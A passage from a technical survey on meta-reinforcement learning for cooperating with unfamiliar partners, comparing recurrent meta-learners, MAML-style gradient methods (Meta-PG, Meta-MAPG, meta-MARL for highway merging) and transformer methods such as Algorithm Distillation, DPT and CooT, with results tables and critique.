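Charakorn and colleagues tried the method on two games. The second was a speaker-listener game with five landmarks. At each step, one landmark holds a reward. The speaker sees which one and sends one of five messages, the listener picks a landmark, and both get 1 point if it holds the reward. Each scripted partner has its own language, which assigns each message to a different landmark.

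There are 120 ways to order five levers and 120 ways to match five messages to five landmarks, so each game has 120 possible partners. Charakorn and colleagues randomly chose 60 for training and kept the other 60 for testing. Each episode lasted 50 steps with a single partner, and the learner started it with an empty memory. They compared four versions of the same recurrent network, which differed only in whether their inputs included the last action and the last reward.

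With both inputs, the learner averaged 35.03 points with the held-out partners in the lever game and 34.94 in the speaker-listener game, over five training runs. Random play would score 10, and a learner with advance knowledge of the partner would score 50. The chance of a reward rose during an episode, as expected if the learner is adapting. The version that received only the reward also adapted, but less effectively. Charakorn and colleagues suggest that this is because the policy outputs probabilities and an outside process samples the action, so the network has no record of which lever it pulled unless it receives this as an input.

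The two versions without the reward scored below random play because of how the partners are balanced. Each lever is in each place equally often across the 120 partners, so a policy that learns nothing about its partner averages exactly 10 over all of them. If such a policy picks up a habit that earns more than 10 with the training half, it must earn less than 10 with the other half.

Charakorn and colleagues conclude that the reward signal is necessary for cooperative skill to emerge. This is true in these two games because the reward is the only information the learner receives that depends on which partner it has. The conclusion may not hold in a game where the learner can watch its partner move around a kitchen, because the partner's movements also provide evidence.

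A score of 35 is clear evidence of adaptation. The network had learned a real search procedure, but a simple rule does better. For each place in the order, or each message, the learner can try options it has not yet ruled out until one works, then stick with it. With five options, the learner misses between zero and four times, two on average, and less often if it also uses the fact that no option appears twice. Over five places or messages, the rule therefore loses at most about ten points and scores 40 or more.

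### Meeting agents from other training runs

Charakorn and colleagues also paired their agents with each other and with independent learners, which had trained in fixed pairs by ordinary reinforcement learning. The average scores out of 50 were as follows.

| Pairing | Lever game | Speaker-listener game |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learner with its training partner | 48.75 | 38.80 |
| Independent learners from different runs | 13.80 | 10.42 |
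| Meta-trained agent with a clone of itself | 49.28 | 30.26 |
| Meta-trained agents from different runs | 30.02 | 30.84 |
| Meta-trained agent with an independent learner | 32.62 | 25.63 |

The independent learners had the same recurrent network as the meta-trained agents, but they did little better than random play with unfamiliar partners. A recurrent network does not by itself prevent rigid conventions, because training with only one partner gives an agent no reward for using its memory to identify that partner.

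The score of 49.28 points with a clone is weak evidence of adaptation, because two copies of one network start with the same habits and a score this close to 50 means they could have lost very few points while searching. Pairs from different runs lack these shared habits and lost 19 points. In the speaker-listener game, agents did no better with a clone than with a stranger. Flexibility also had a drawback, as the independent learners scored 8 points more with the partner they knew.

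The bottom row is the most interesting because it pairs the meta-trained agents, which had practised only with scripted partners, with independent learners that had developed their own behaviour. The meta-trained agents still adapted, though somewhat less well in the speaker-listener game. However, the independent learners had learned to solve the same tiny games, in which a successful partner can do little except follow some order of levers or some assignment of messages.

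### More partners, other partners, longer episodes

Charakorn and colleagues compared training with 15, 30, 45 and 60 partners, keeping the total number of steps the same. The more partners they used in training, the higher the scores with unseen partners. Their poster on a shorter version of the work, *Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agents Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, reports the same trend for 5 to 20 partners.

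They then kept 60 training partners but chose them to be alike. In the speaker-listener game, for example, they sorted the languages in dictionary order and trained on the first half. The learner did as well as before with its training partners, but its scores with the remaining 60 fell significantly. The simple search rule works equally well with every partner in the game, so its scores would not have fallen. The network must have learned something narrower, such as which orders or languages to expect. The objective encourages this because a shortcut that works with all the training partners gets more reward than a search that would work with anyone.

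Longer episodes were less of a problem. Performance stayed stable throughout episodes of 500 steps, ten times as long as those in training. The learner also adapted when its partner changed during an episode, although it had never met two partners in one episode during training. In the lever game, a new partner arrived every 50 steps. In the speaker-listener game, where adaptation took longer, the intervals alternated between 50 and 200 steps, and the learner adapted much more slowly to the later partners than to the first.

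Charakorn and colleagues think the network learned to treat an empty hidden state as the sign of a new partner. When the partner changes without a reset, this sign is missing, and the memory still holds the old partner's language. They propose a separate detector that clears the memory when behaviour changes, much like the rule PACE applies to its history. They do not explain why the lever game showed no such slowdown.

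### Sparse rewards and long tasks

Both games give a reward at every step where the two players match, and Charakorn and colleagues acknowledge that this makes adaptation easy to learn. After each pull, the agent finds out immediately whether its guess was right.

If the lever game gave a reward only after five correct pulls in a row, starting from the beginning of the partner's order, the learner could test only whole orders. There are 120 of these, and an episode has room for ten, so even a systematic search would find the right one in only one episode out of twelve. In the other eleven, the learner would get no positive evidence about its partner, and the outer loop would have no successes to learn from. Training in the outer loop would have to teach the learner to search using a few lucky episodes, most of which would end soon after the learner found the right order.

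In long tasks, the training algorithm has to connect a reward with something the network stored hundreds of steps earlier, and the gradient tends to vanish or explode as it passes back through that many hidden states. Duan and colleagues used a recurrent unit designed to reduce this problem, but still expected that very long horizons might require a better architecture. The hidden state also has a fixed size, so information about the partner competes for space with everything the learner has seen since.

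This fits the mixed results of plain recurrent policies. They did poorly in PACE's version of Overcooked, where the clue to the partner was behind a wall, but well in Chicken, where a few moves revealed the partner's type.

### Larger memories

Bauer, Baumli and colleagues at DeepMind applied the same approach at a much larger scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). They trained an agent called AdA in simulated 3D worlds where players combine objects according to rules that may be partly hidden. AdA receives a reward only while its goal is met. It gets several attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds, and keeps its memory between attempts.

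A plain recurrent network did not adapt in these worlds. Adding attention, which let the network look up individual stored steps as well as its running summary, recovered most of the performance of the best design, a transformer of the same total size. AdA's transformer learned by reinforcement from its own experience, unlike the transformers that learn from recorded play.

Adaptation depended on how the agents were trained as well as on better memory. Most random tasks are too hard or too easy to learn from, and agents trained on a uniform sample did much worse than agents trained on tasks selected to be at the edge of their ability. In the two-player setting, the largest network, when trained from scratch, performed worse than one with less than a tenth as many Transformer parameters. It overtook the smaller network only when it spent the first part of its training imitating a small, already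 trained teacher.

AdA's adaptation also depended on how long it had practised adapting. An agent trained with at most six attempts per task stopped improving after about thirteen. One trained with up to 24 attempts and a longer memory kept adapting for more than half an hour of play. However, AdA showed no sign of giving up early reward to gain information. Its first-attempt scores were nearly identical whether it had one attempt or eight, although it received this number as an input. Bauer and colleagues think this may be the best policy for their tasks, or may result from discounting and from counting the reward of every attempt. The second possibility would be a weakness in an agent that has to give up reward to probe a partner.

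Researchers are still working on better memories. *METTA* (2026) tests a neural memory that adapts during use. In robot-control experiments, this memory performs substantially better than RL² on unfamiliar kinds of task. The tasks involve only one agent, so they don't test adaptation to a partner who reacts to the learner.

### Large-scale agents with co-players

Bauer and colleagues trained a version of AdA with partners. Half of its tasks were cooperative games for two players who had the same goal but might see different parts of the rules. The pool of partners began with one that acted at random. The team added a snapshot of AdA after every 500 million frames of training, so the partners gradually became more capable.

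Two copies of AdA improved with repeated attempts on almost 90% of a test set of new cooperative tasks. In one task they learned to pass objects over a wall, and they coordinated their movements and divided the work without any special reward for doing so. The team also paired AdA with either a copy of itself or a random partner on 216 tasks that one player could solve alone. The pair of copies did far better, which the team takes as evidence that they divide the labour.

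This is weak evidence that AdA can adapt to unfamiliar partners. The task was new, but the partner had the same weights as AdA and therefore the same habits. In the lever game, an agent scored 19 points more with a clone than with an agent from another run. A partner that acts at random has no convention to discover. A more informative comparison would keep the task fixed and pair AdA with competent agents from other training runs, or with people. The study included 100 human players, but only as a benchmark on the single-player tasks.

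*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) trained an earlier DeepMind agent, which had a memory, alongside an expert that knew the way through a simulated landscape. The expert was sometimes absent during training, so the agent could not always follow it and learned to remember its demonstrations. The agent could recall a demonstration long after the expert had left, within the same episode. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), an overview of DeepMind's work, adds that the agent could pick up new behaviour from a single human demonstration, although it had never trained on human data.

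Here the agent responds to a person it has never met, which AdA's two-player tests did not examine. But it learns from the expert where to go and can then manage alone, whereas an agent in the speaker-listener game has to understand its partner for as long as the game lasts. *Multi-agent In-context Coordination via Decentralized Memory Retrieval* (2025) differs in another way, as its memory helps whole teams adapt together to new tasks rather than helping one agent adapt to new partners.

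*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) is a more direct successor. They trained sequence models, networks that take the history of play as input, with a diverse set of co-players whose interests differed from their own. The agents learned to find a best response to the current co-player within an episode, with no built-in assumptions about how the co-player learns. This ability also made them vulnerable to extortion, because a co-player can exploit the agent's adaptation to push it towards terms that favour the co-player. According to Weis and colleagues, when both sides adapt in this way, their pressure on each other leads to cooperation.

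## Adapting through gradient steps

A learner can adapt by changing its weights instead of relying on memory. It plays a few episodes, estimates which change would have earned more reward, and takes a step in that direction. Ordinary reinforcement learning works this way too, but the Hanabi agents needed millions of interactions to adapt to new partners. Meta-learning can keep this learning rule and search for starting weights from which a few steps are enough.

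Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the standard method, MAML. With every new partner, the learner starts from the same weights $\theta$. If $J_p(\theta)$ is its expected return with partner $p$, one gradient step of size $\alpha$ gives

$$\theta'_p = \theta + \alpha \nabla J_p(\theta),$$

and the outer loop looks for the $\theta$ that maximises

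$$\mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mathcal{P}} \left[ J_p(\theta'_p) \right].$$

This objective does not include the return of $\theta$ itself, so the starting policy may play badly as long as one gradient step turns it into a good one. The method is called "model-agnostic" because it works with any network that learns by gradient steps, with or without a memory.

### A start that can still be moved

Suppose a game has two levers, A and B. Half of all partners want A, half want B, and the learner gets a reward of 1 for pulling the lever its partner wants. The learner pulls A with probability $\sigma(\theta) = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$, knows the exact gradient, and takes steps of size 4.

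With a partner who wants A, the expected return is $\sigma(\theta)$, and its slope is $\sigma(\theta)(1 - \sigma(\theta))$. With a partner who wants B, the slope has the same size and the opposite sign. At $\theta = 0$ the slope is 0.25 in size, so one step moves $\theta$ to 1 or −1, depending on the partner. At $\theta = 3$, where the learner pulls A 95% of the time, the slope is 0.045 in size, and one step moves $\theta$ to 3.18 or 2.82.

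| Start | Average before adapting | After one step, partner wants A | After one step, partner wants B | Average after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta = 0$ | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| $\theta = 3$ | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.51 |

The starting points $\theta = 0$ and $\theta = 3$ perform equally well before the learner adapts, but it can adapt easily only from 0. If its partner wants B, a learner starting at 3 needs nine gradient steps to do better than a learner starting at 0 does after one. Ordinary training on a mixture of partners cannot find the better starting point, because the average return before adapting is 0.50 for every value of $\theta$, so the gradient is zero everywhere.

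Some of Finn and colleagues' robot experiments had much the same structure. A simulated cheetah or four-legged "ant" had to run either forwards or backwards, and could learn which only from its reward. Starting from MAML's initial weights, it ran well after two or three gradient steps. A policy pretrained on all the tasks adapted much more slowly, sometimes more slowly than a network with random weights. These tasks involved no partner, but the results confirm that training on many tasks does not necessarily produce a good starting point for adaptation.

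*On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, 2021) describes a different method that reaches a similar starting point. The method splits the learner's network into a task module, which all partners share, and a separate module for each partner. The policy multiplies the two modules' action probabilities. During training, a penalty pulls the task module towards the average of the best responses to all partners. In the two-lever game, this average gives A and B equal probability, as $\theta = 0$ does. Where the same action is best with every partner, the average already favours that action, so the learner has little to relearn. With a new partner, the learner keeps the task module, adds a new partner module and trains both.

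Shih and colleagues report quick adaptation in a lever game, a block-placing task and a small version of Hanabi. However, their model assumes that a partner's choice in one situation gives no information about its choices in others. Learners that hold a belief about their partner's type depend on such information.

### What the outer gradient passes through

To improve the start, the outer loop has to know how a small change in $\theta$ affects the return after the step. By the chain rule,

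$$\nabla_\theta J_p(\theta'_p) = \left( I + \alpha \nabla^2 J_p(\theta) \right) \nabla J_p(\theta'_p).$$

The factor on the right describes how the adapted weights affect the return, and the bracket describes how the starting weights affect the adapted ones. The bracket contains second derivatives because the gradient step already contains first derivatives. Software can compute the outer gradient without writing out the whole matrix of second derivatives, but doing so takes an extra backward pass through the network.

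First-order MAML leaves out the second derivatives and treats the bracket as 1. In the lever game at $\theta = 3$, the full outer gradient is −0.0149 and the first-order version is −0.0074, so each first-order step moves the start in the right direction but only about half as far. In one image-recognition test by Finn and colleagues, the first-order version was almost as accurate as the full method (48.1% against 48.7% with one example per class) and made the network computation about a third faster.

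A learner that estimates its gradient from play has another dependence to deal with, because $\theta$ also determines which episodes it sees before the step. Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments*, derive the outer gradient for this case. With $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_K$ for the episodes before the step, $\tau'$ for an episode after it and $R$ for the return, it is

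$$\mathbb{E} \left[ R(\tau') \left( \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta'}(\tau') + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_k) \right) \right].$$

The sum makes the early behaviour more likely if a good update followed it, regardless of the reward that behaviour earned at the time. A MAML learner can therefore, in principle, learn to probe its partner, but the signal is noisy because the return after the update serves as feedback on every action in all the episodes before it.

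### Opponents that keep changing

MAML evaluates the adapted policy against the same partner that supplied the data. Al-Shedivat and colleagues wanted an agent that could adapt to an opponent that improves from one round to the next. Their method, which later work calls Meta-PG, collects episodes against one version of the opponent, takes a few gradient steps, and evaluates the adapted policy against the next version. The outer loop can then find updates that anticipate how the opponent will change, provided that the current episodes contain some information about the next version.

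The learner takes three gradient steps per update, and the outer loop also learns the step sizes. Each update starts from $\theta$ rather than from the last adapted policy, because training on chained updates was unstable and often diverged. But the gradient at $\theta$ requires episodes played with $\theta$, and at test time the learner is already playing with its adapted policy. It therefore weights each old episode by the episode's probability under $\theta$ divided by its probability under the policy that produced it.

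The test was RoboSumo, a simulated sumo match between multi-legged robots. The opponents had trained by self-play, which saved a copy after every iteration. In each round the learner had three episodes to respond to a newer copy, which had 90 more episodes of self-play than the previous one. The comparison methods were a fixed policy, the recurrent learner RL², and "tracking", which continues ordinary PPO training during the test. Meta-PG improved its win rate within about 100 episodes in most match-ups, while the other methods often did worse as the opponent improved.

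Meta-PG's advantage was limited to short rounds. With more than 50 episodes per round, agents that used tracking also learned to compete with the opponents, whereas Meta-PG did about equally well with 3 episodes and with 90. Three gradient steps from a fixed starting point cannot make much use of extra data. Al-Shedivat and colleagues also ran a tournament among 105 agents with different bodies, networks and ways of adapting, and the meta-learned agents had the highest skill ratings in every category. RL² did no better in the tournament than a plain recurrent policy.

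These results warrant caution. A later team found training in RoboSumo very sensitive to the weights on the different rewards, and could not reproduce the results with the default weights. The opponent's improvement was also prerecorded, so the learner's behavior could not affect it.

### When the partner learns from the learner

If the partner learns from the games it plays with the learner, the learner's behaviour is part of the partner's training data. In *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2021) derived the gradient for this situation and called the method Meta-MAPG.

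Let the learner start with weights $\theta_0$ and the partner with $\psi_0$. They play a batch of episodes $\tau_0$, each takes a gradient step on its own expected return, and they play a second batch $\tau_1$ with the new weights $\theta_1$ and $\psi_1$. If $G$ is the learner's return, it can expect to earn

$$V = \sum_{\tau_0} p(\tau_0 \mid \theta_0, \psi_0) \sum_{\tau_1} p(\tau_1 \mid \theta_1, \psi_1)\, G(\tau_1)$$

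in the second batch. The outer loop controls only $\theta_0$, but $\theta_0$ affects this sum in three ways. It changes the probability of the first episodes. It changes $\theta_1$, since the learner's step starts from it. And it changes $\psi_1$, because the partner's step follows the partner's return, which depends on how the learner plays.

To differentiate $V$, one uses the identity $\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p$. The probability of an episode is a product of the learner's action probabilities, the partner's action probabilities and the transition probabilities of the environment. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, from which the transition probabilities drop out because they do not depend on anybody's weights. This leaves

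$$\nabla_{\theta_0} V = \mathbb{E} \Big[ G(\tau_1) \Big( \underbrace{\nabla_{\theta_0} \log \pi(\tau_0 \mid \theta_0)}_{\text{current policy}} + \underbrace{\nabla_{\theta_0} \log \pi(\tau_1 \mid \theta_1)}_{\text{own learning}} + \underbrace{\nabla_{\theta_0} \log \pi(\tau_1 \mid \psi_1)}_{\text{partner's learning}} \Big) \Big].$$

Over a longer series of updates, the own-learning and partner's-learning terms become sums over all later batches. Without the partner's-learning term, the formula is the Meta-PG gradient, which is correct only if the learner does not influence how its partner learns.

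A small game from the same work shows how much the missing term can matter. The learner picks a number $x$ and its opponent picks a number $y$. The learner earns $xy$ and the opponent earns $-xy$. Both then take a gradient step of size 0.75, so $x_1 = x_0 + 0.75 y_0$ and $y_1 = y_0 - 0.75 x_0$.

Suppose the opponent starts at 1. A learner that starts at 0 moves to 0.75 while the opponent stays at 1, so it earns 0.75 after the update. The Meta-PG gradient, $y_1$, is positive, so meta-training raises $x_0$. But raising $x_0$ also lowers $y_1$, and training stops only at $x_0 = 4/3$, where $y_1 = 0$ and the learner earns nothing. The full gradient, $y_1 - 0.75 x_1$, includes this effect. Training with it stops at $x_0 \approx 0.29$, where the learner earns 0.81. Kim and colleagues trained both methods against randomly drawn opponents and found the same pattern, with Meta-PG getting worse as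 it trained.

### Mixed, competitive and cooperative games

Kim and colleagues compared Meta-MAPG with Meta-PG, REINFORCE (a plain policy gradient method), and LOLA-DiCE in larger games. LOLA-DiCE accounts for the partner's learning but not the learner's own, and it has no meta-training. All partners learned by policy gradient during the test.

The mixed game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The partners began with a tendency to cooperate or to defect, and the learner did not know which. Total reward over successive updates was 13.77 for Meta-MAPG and 6.13 for Meta-PG. With partners from a clearly different distribution, the totals were 11.12 and 7.60. Meta-PG did better with the unfamiliar partners than with the familiar ones, so the two test sets probably differ in difficulty, and the fall in Meta-MAPG's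 score is not a clean measure of how well it generalises. Meta-MAPG got its lead by cooperating at first and exploiting the partner later, which is good adaptation only from the learner's point of view.

In rock-paper-scissors, the other methods exploited the opponent's initial preference, for instance by playing rock against an opponent who favoured scissors. The opponent soon learned to play all three moves equally often, and the advantage disappeared. Meta-MAPG lost slightly in the first two batches but won much more in the later ones. It also did better than Meta-PG with three and four players, although both methods' scores fell as the number of players grew.

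The cooperative test is the closest to the problem of unfamiliar partners. One agent controlled the front legs of a simulated cheetah and the other controlled the back legs, and the cheetah had to run to the right. The partner had first learned to run left, and test partners had practised this for considerably longer than those in meta-training. Meta-MAPG and Meta-PG both got higher rewards than LOLA-DiCE and REINFORCE, but there was little difference between the two. Kim and colleagues explain that a partner with the same reward already learns in a direction that suits the learner, so there is little to gain from steering it. The experiment also allowed only two updates, compared with seven in the other games, which left less time for steering to help. The evidence from cooperative play therefore supports meta-learning the initial policy, but not adding the term for influencing the partner's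 learning.

### A shared start for a whole road

A driving study from October 2026 applies MAML to many agents at once. Yan, Vamvoudakis and Liu (2026), in *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies*, consider a distribution of games, each with its own rewards. All agents start from a joint policy $\theta = (\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N)$ and adapt to game $m$ by a rule $U_m$. Agent $i$ can then expect

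$$\Psi_i(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_m \left[ J_{i,m}(U_m(\theta)) \right],$$

its return after everyone has adapted. The starting policies form a meta-Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its own $\Psi_i$ by changing only its own start. An ordinary Nash equilibrium has the same property for the policies themselves.

Gradient methods can only search for stationary points, where no small change helps, so Yan and colleagues ask when such a point is a meta-Nash equilibrium. Their theorem shows that two conditions are sufficient. First, each agent's set of possible weights must be closed, bounded and convex, with $\Psi_i$ smooth on it. Second, whenever an agent could gain from a large change to its starting weights, a small change must bring at least a fixed fraction of that gain. This second condition rules out local peaks where gradient ascent would get stuck. Yan and colleagues assume it by analogy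 with a known result for ordinary games but do not prove it for neural networks.

Their algorithm uses a class of games that have a potential, a single function $\Phi$ that changes by the same amount as an agent's return when that agent alone changes its policy. All agents can then perform gradient ascent on $\Phi$, and the method becomes ordinary MAML with $\Phi$ in place of the return. Yan and colleagues prove that the game over starting policies also has a potential if each agent adapts independently of the others' policies. A gradient step does not meet this condition, because its direction depends on the others' policies. The theory therefore motivates the algorithm but does not guarantee that it finds a meta-Nash equilibrium.

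The experiment simulated a car joining a highway from a ramp, with four cars ahead and four behind. The games differed in how much priority the eight surrounding cars gave to keeping their speed, and so in how aggressive they were. In three example games, the meta-trained policy needed about ten gradient steps to come close to a policy trained specifically for that game, and it got there faster than a policy trained for a different game. Yan and colleagues then tested the policies on 5,000 starting situations from 50 games.

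| Measure | Trained for the test game | Adapted from the meta-trained start | Adapted from another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Mean closest distance between cars (m) | 14.95 | 14.98 | 13.18 |
| Mean speed of the merging car (m/s) | 11.77 | 12.20 | 11.49 |
| Mean jerk of the merging car (m/s³) | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.12 |

Six collisions are too few for a firm conclusion about safety, especially since they could all come from one or two of the 50 games. The merging car also changed its acceleration more abruptly after meta-training, so its passengers would have a rougher ride.

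More importantly, no car in this study encounters an unfamiliar partner. All nine use the same network, see the positions and speeds of all the others, start from the same meta-trained weights and adapt together to a new game. A single learner among unfamiliar drivers could not update the other drivers' policies along with its own, or assume they had started from compatible ones. The study shows fast adaptation by a whole team, which is closer to adapting to a new task than to ad hoc teamwork.

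When all agents adapt, a rising team score is also weak evidence that any one agent has improved. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested a learning rule that had been meta-learned on single-agent tasks. In a short navigation experiment, the team's return rose by 1.066 while learner and partner trained together. When they paired the trained learner with the partner's original, untrained policy, it earned 0.119 less than the untrained learner had. An untrained partner is a crude test of skill, but the result shows that most of a team's progress can depend on the partner having changed too.

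Luo and Li also let the partner learn in a separate copy of the environment, so that it still improved but no longer in response to the learner. After longer training in a navigation task, these learners succeeded with unfamiliar partners 56% of the time, compared with 46% for learners whose partners had adapted to them. In a flocking task, training the partner separately made learning much worse. Whether a learner should practise with partners that adapt to it may therefore depend on the game.

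### What gradient steps cost

The two-lever example used exact gradients, which no real learner has. Suppose the learner at $\theta = 0$ instead estimates its gradient from a single pull, multiplying the reward by the gradient of the log-probability of its action. If it pulls the right lever, it moves to 2 or −2, depending on which lever that is, and scores 0.88 from then on. If it pulls the wrong one, the reward and the estimated gradient are both 0, so it learns nothing. Its average score after one step is 0.69, compared with 0.73 using the exact gradient. Subtracting the average reward of 0.5 from the reward for the pull removes the noise in this game but only reduces it in larger ones. A learner with a memory wouldn't need a gradient estimate, since it could switch levers after one failed pull.

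The usual remedy is to collect more episodes. Finn and colleagues used 20 per gradient step in most of their robot tasks and 40 in one. Each further step requires new episodes with the updated policy. In the prisoner's dilemma, Kim and colleagues found that scores generally fell as they reduced the number of episodes per update from 64 to 4. PACE had only five episodes in total with each test partner in Overcooked, so a learner that needs 20 for its first step would never have updated its policy. Al-Shedivat and colleagues managed with three new episodes per round, but only by reusing up to 75 old ones. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) consider fine-tuning impractical for few-shot coordination because it takes so many interactions.

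Gradient steps also require a reward signal at test time, whereas a learner that watches its partner's actions can adapt before it receives any reward. The sumo robots continued to receive extra rewards for moving towards the opponent and staying near the centre of the ring. Al-Shedivat and colleagues doubt that their method would work if rewards were sparse. They also report that second derivatives made training about ten times slower than with the other methods.

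During meta-training, Meta-MAPG also needs the partner's weights and the rule by which the partner updates them. At test time it uses only its own observations and rewards. Kim and colleagues also tried a version that infers the partner's weights from the partner's actions. It did better than Meta-PG but worse than the version with full access, and it still assumed that the partner learns by policy gradient. A designer can provide the weights and update rule of a simulated partner, but nobody can write down the update rule of a human partner.

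Finally, MAML's objective ignores the learner's performance before its first gradient step. In a test where a six-legged robot gradually lost the use of two legs, the meta-learned policy did worse than all the others in the first episode, matched them after one or two more, and was clearly the best by the sixth. A designer could include the early episodes in the objective, though this discourages probing. A poor first episode may only lose a few points in a card game, but it could cause an accident on a road. Yan and colleagues counted collisions only for policies that had already adapted, so the risk during the first ten or so gradient steps remains unmeasured.

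## Adapting from recorded interactions with transformers

When Duan and colleagues trained their recurrent network to imitate recorded choices of the Gittins strategy, it learned to search better than it had with reinforcement learning. Imitation can therefore replace reinforcement learning in the hardest part of the outer loop. A designer records interactions with many partners, then trains a network to predict the recorded actions. At test time, the network adapts in context, using the history it receives as input.

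The network is usually a transformer, which can attend directly to earlier steps, whereas the recurrent agents trained online must compress the history into one hidden state. The two common training methods differ in what the recordings must contain and which action the network predicts.

### Algorithm Distillation

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced Algorithm Distillation in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. Its data are learning histories. With each training partner, an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent starts from scratch, and the designer records its episodes in order, from poor early play to good late play. The transformer then minimises

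$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E} \left[ -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) \right],$$

where $a_t$ is the action the recorded agent took and $h_t$ is the history before it, which spans several episodes. The loss is low if the network gives the recorded action a high probability, whether or not that action was any good.

The network can still learn to improve, because the recorded agents improve and it has to predict their actions. For example, in the game with five levers and a partner who always pulls the same one, the recorded agents might try untested levers at random until they get a reward, then repeat the successful lever. After misses on levers 2 and 5, they pull levers 1, 3 and 4 equally often, so the best prediction gives each a probability of 1/3. After a reward on lever 3, the best prediction gives lever 3 a probability of 1. If the network plays with a new partner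 and samples its actions from these predictions, it carries out the same search and averages 8 points over ten rounds.

The network also copies how quickly the recorded agent improves. If an agent needs thousands of episodes to improve, any few consecutive episodes look almost alike, and the network can predict the next action well by imitating the level of skill in its input. The input must therefore be long enough to show the improvement, or the designer has to leave out some of the episodes.

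### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer, or DPT, comes from *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023). It needs no learning histories, but it does need the right answers. Each training example consists of a context $C$ of past interaction with one partner, a query state $s$, and the best action $a^*$ in that state with that partner. The loss is

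$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E} \left[ -\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid s, C) \right].$$

The context can show good or bad play, in any order. The labels $a^*$ usually come from a best response trained separately for each partner.

Nobody tells the network which partner it has, so it must use the context to work out whose best response the label comes from. If the query state gives no further clue, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is

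$$\pi(a \mid s, C) = \sum_k \beta_C(k)\, \mathrm{BR}_k(a \mid s),$$

where $\beta_C(k)$ is the Bayesian belief in partner $k$ after seeing $C$, and $\mathrm{BR}_k$ is the best response to that partner. In the lever game, a context with two misses again leaves three levers with a probability of 1/3 each. If the context also shows the partner's pulls, one round is enough to identify the partner, and DPT averages 9.2 points. Algorithm Distillation reaches that score only if the recorded agents already made use of the partner's pulls.

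DPT mixes best responses as RecBayes mixes its stored policies, so it also never takes the safe action in the one-round guessing game. Nor do these best responses include walking around a wall to watch the partner, as PACE learned to do, because each one already fits its partner and needs no more information. Algorithm Distillation can copy exploration from the recorded agent, but ordinary reinforcement learning explores mostly through random variation in its actions, which is a poor example of deliberate probing.

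### CooT and partners with hidden preferences

Wang and colleagues' Coordination Transformer (CooT), presented at ICML in 2026, uses the DPT method to adapt to partners. To produce varied partners, Wang and colleagues gave them hidden rewards for particular events. In most Overcooked kitchens, for example, a partner might gain 10 points or lose 20 for picking up an onion, and receive a small bonus or penalty for standing still. Each partner trained with a second agent that learned the best response to it.

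The training set used 36 pairs of this kind, including 15 from another method for producing varied partners. Each example contained five episodes of a pair's play as context, plus a query state from the recordings and a few of the states before it. The network had to predict the best response's action. With 125 contexts per pair and 70 queries per context, each kitchen had 315,000 examples.

At test time the context starts empty. After each episode, CooT adds that episode to the context and, once there are five, drops the oldest. The early test contexts contain CooT's own mistakes, unlike the training contexts, which contain a best response playing well. Wang and colleagues hid some of the older episodes during training, which at least prepared the network for incomplete contexts.

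CooT was tested in five kitchens. Asymmetric Advantages and Bothway Coordination put the players in separate areas. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, both players move around a narrow loop and can block each other. The fifth kitchen is a version of Coordination Ring with tomatoes and more recipes. CooT played 50 consecutive episodes with each held-out partner, with 15 partners in the fifth kitchen and 10 in each of the others.

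The comparison methods included behaviour cloning, which predicts the same best-response actions from the current state alone. HSP uses reinforcement learning to train one recurrent policy with a population of partners that have hidden preferences. The average returns over three training runs were as follows.

| Kitchen | CooT | HSP | Behaviour cloning | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 38.3 | 41.1 | 26.2 | 33.9 |
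| Coordination Ring, more recipes | 46.0 | 29.4 | 9.0 | 4.4 |
| Counter Circuit | 28.3 | 21.4 | 10.8 | 2.4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 129.5 | 134.0 | 108.8 | 124.1 |
| Bothway Coordination | 101.9 | 55.0 | 99.0 | 14.9 |
| Average | 68.8 | 56.2 | 50.8 | 36.0 |

About three quarters of CooT's overall lead over HSP comes from the Bothway Coordination kitchen, where behaviour cloning does nearly as well as CooT without any context. CooT's lead in that kitchen therefore reflects learning from best-response recordings more than adapting to a partner. Across the other kitchens, CooT averages 60.5 and HSP 56.5.

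Counter Circuit and the ring with more recipes provide better evidence of adaptation. A recurrent version of behaviour cloning, whose memory covers only the current episode, scored 15.2 and 22.0 there, compared with CooT's 28.3 and 46.0. Both methods learned from best-response actions, so CooT's access to earlier episodes probably accounts for much of the difference, although the networks also differ in design.

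On average, CooT scored 57% of what each partner's best response scored, and only 30% in Counter Circuit. Fine-tuning HSP on the test episodes with gradient steps did not help, and its average score afterwards was 56.3. PACE did much worse than in Ma and colleagues' own experiments. Wang and colleagues suspect that training its encoder, identifier and policy together was unstable, so PACE may have done badly because of how it trained in these kitchens rather than because the idea is flawed.

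### How many episodes CooT needs

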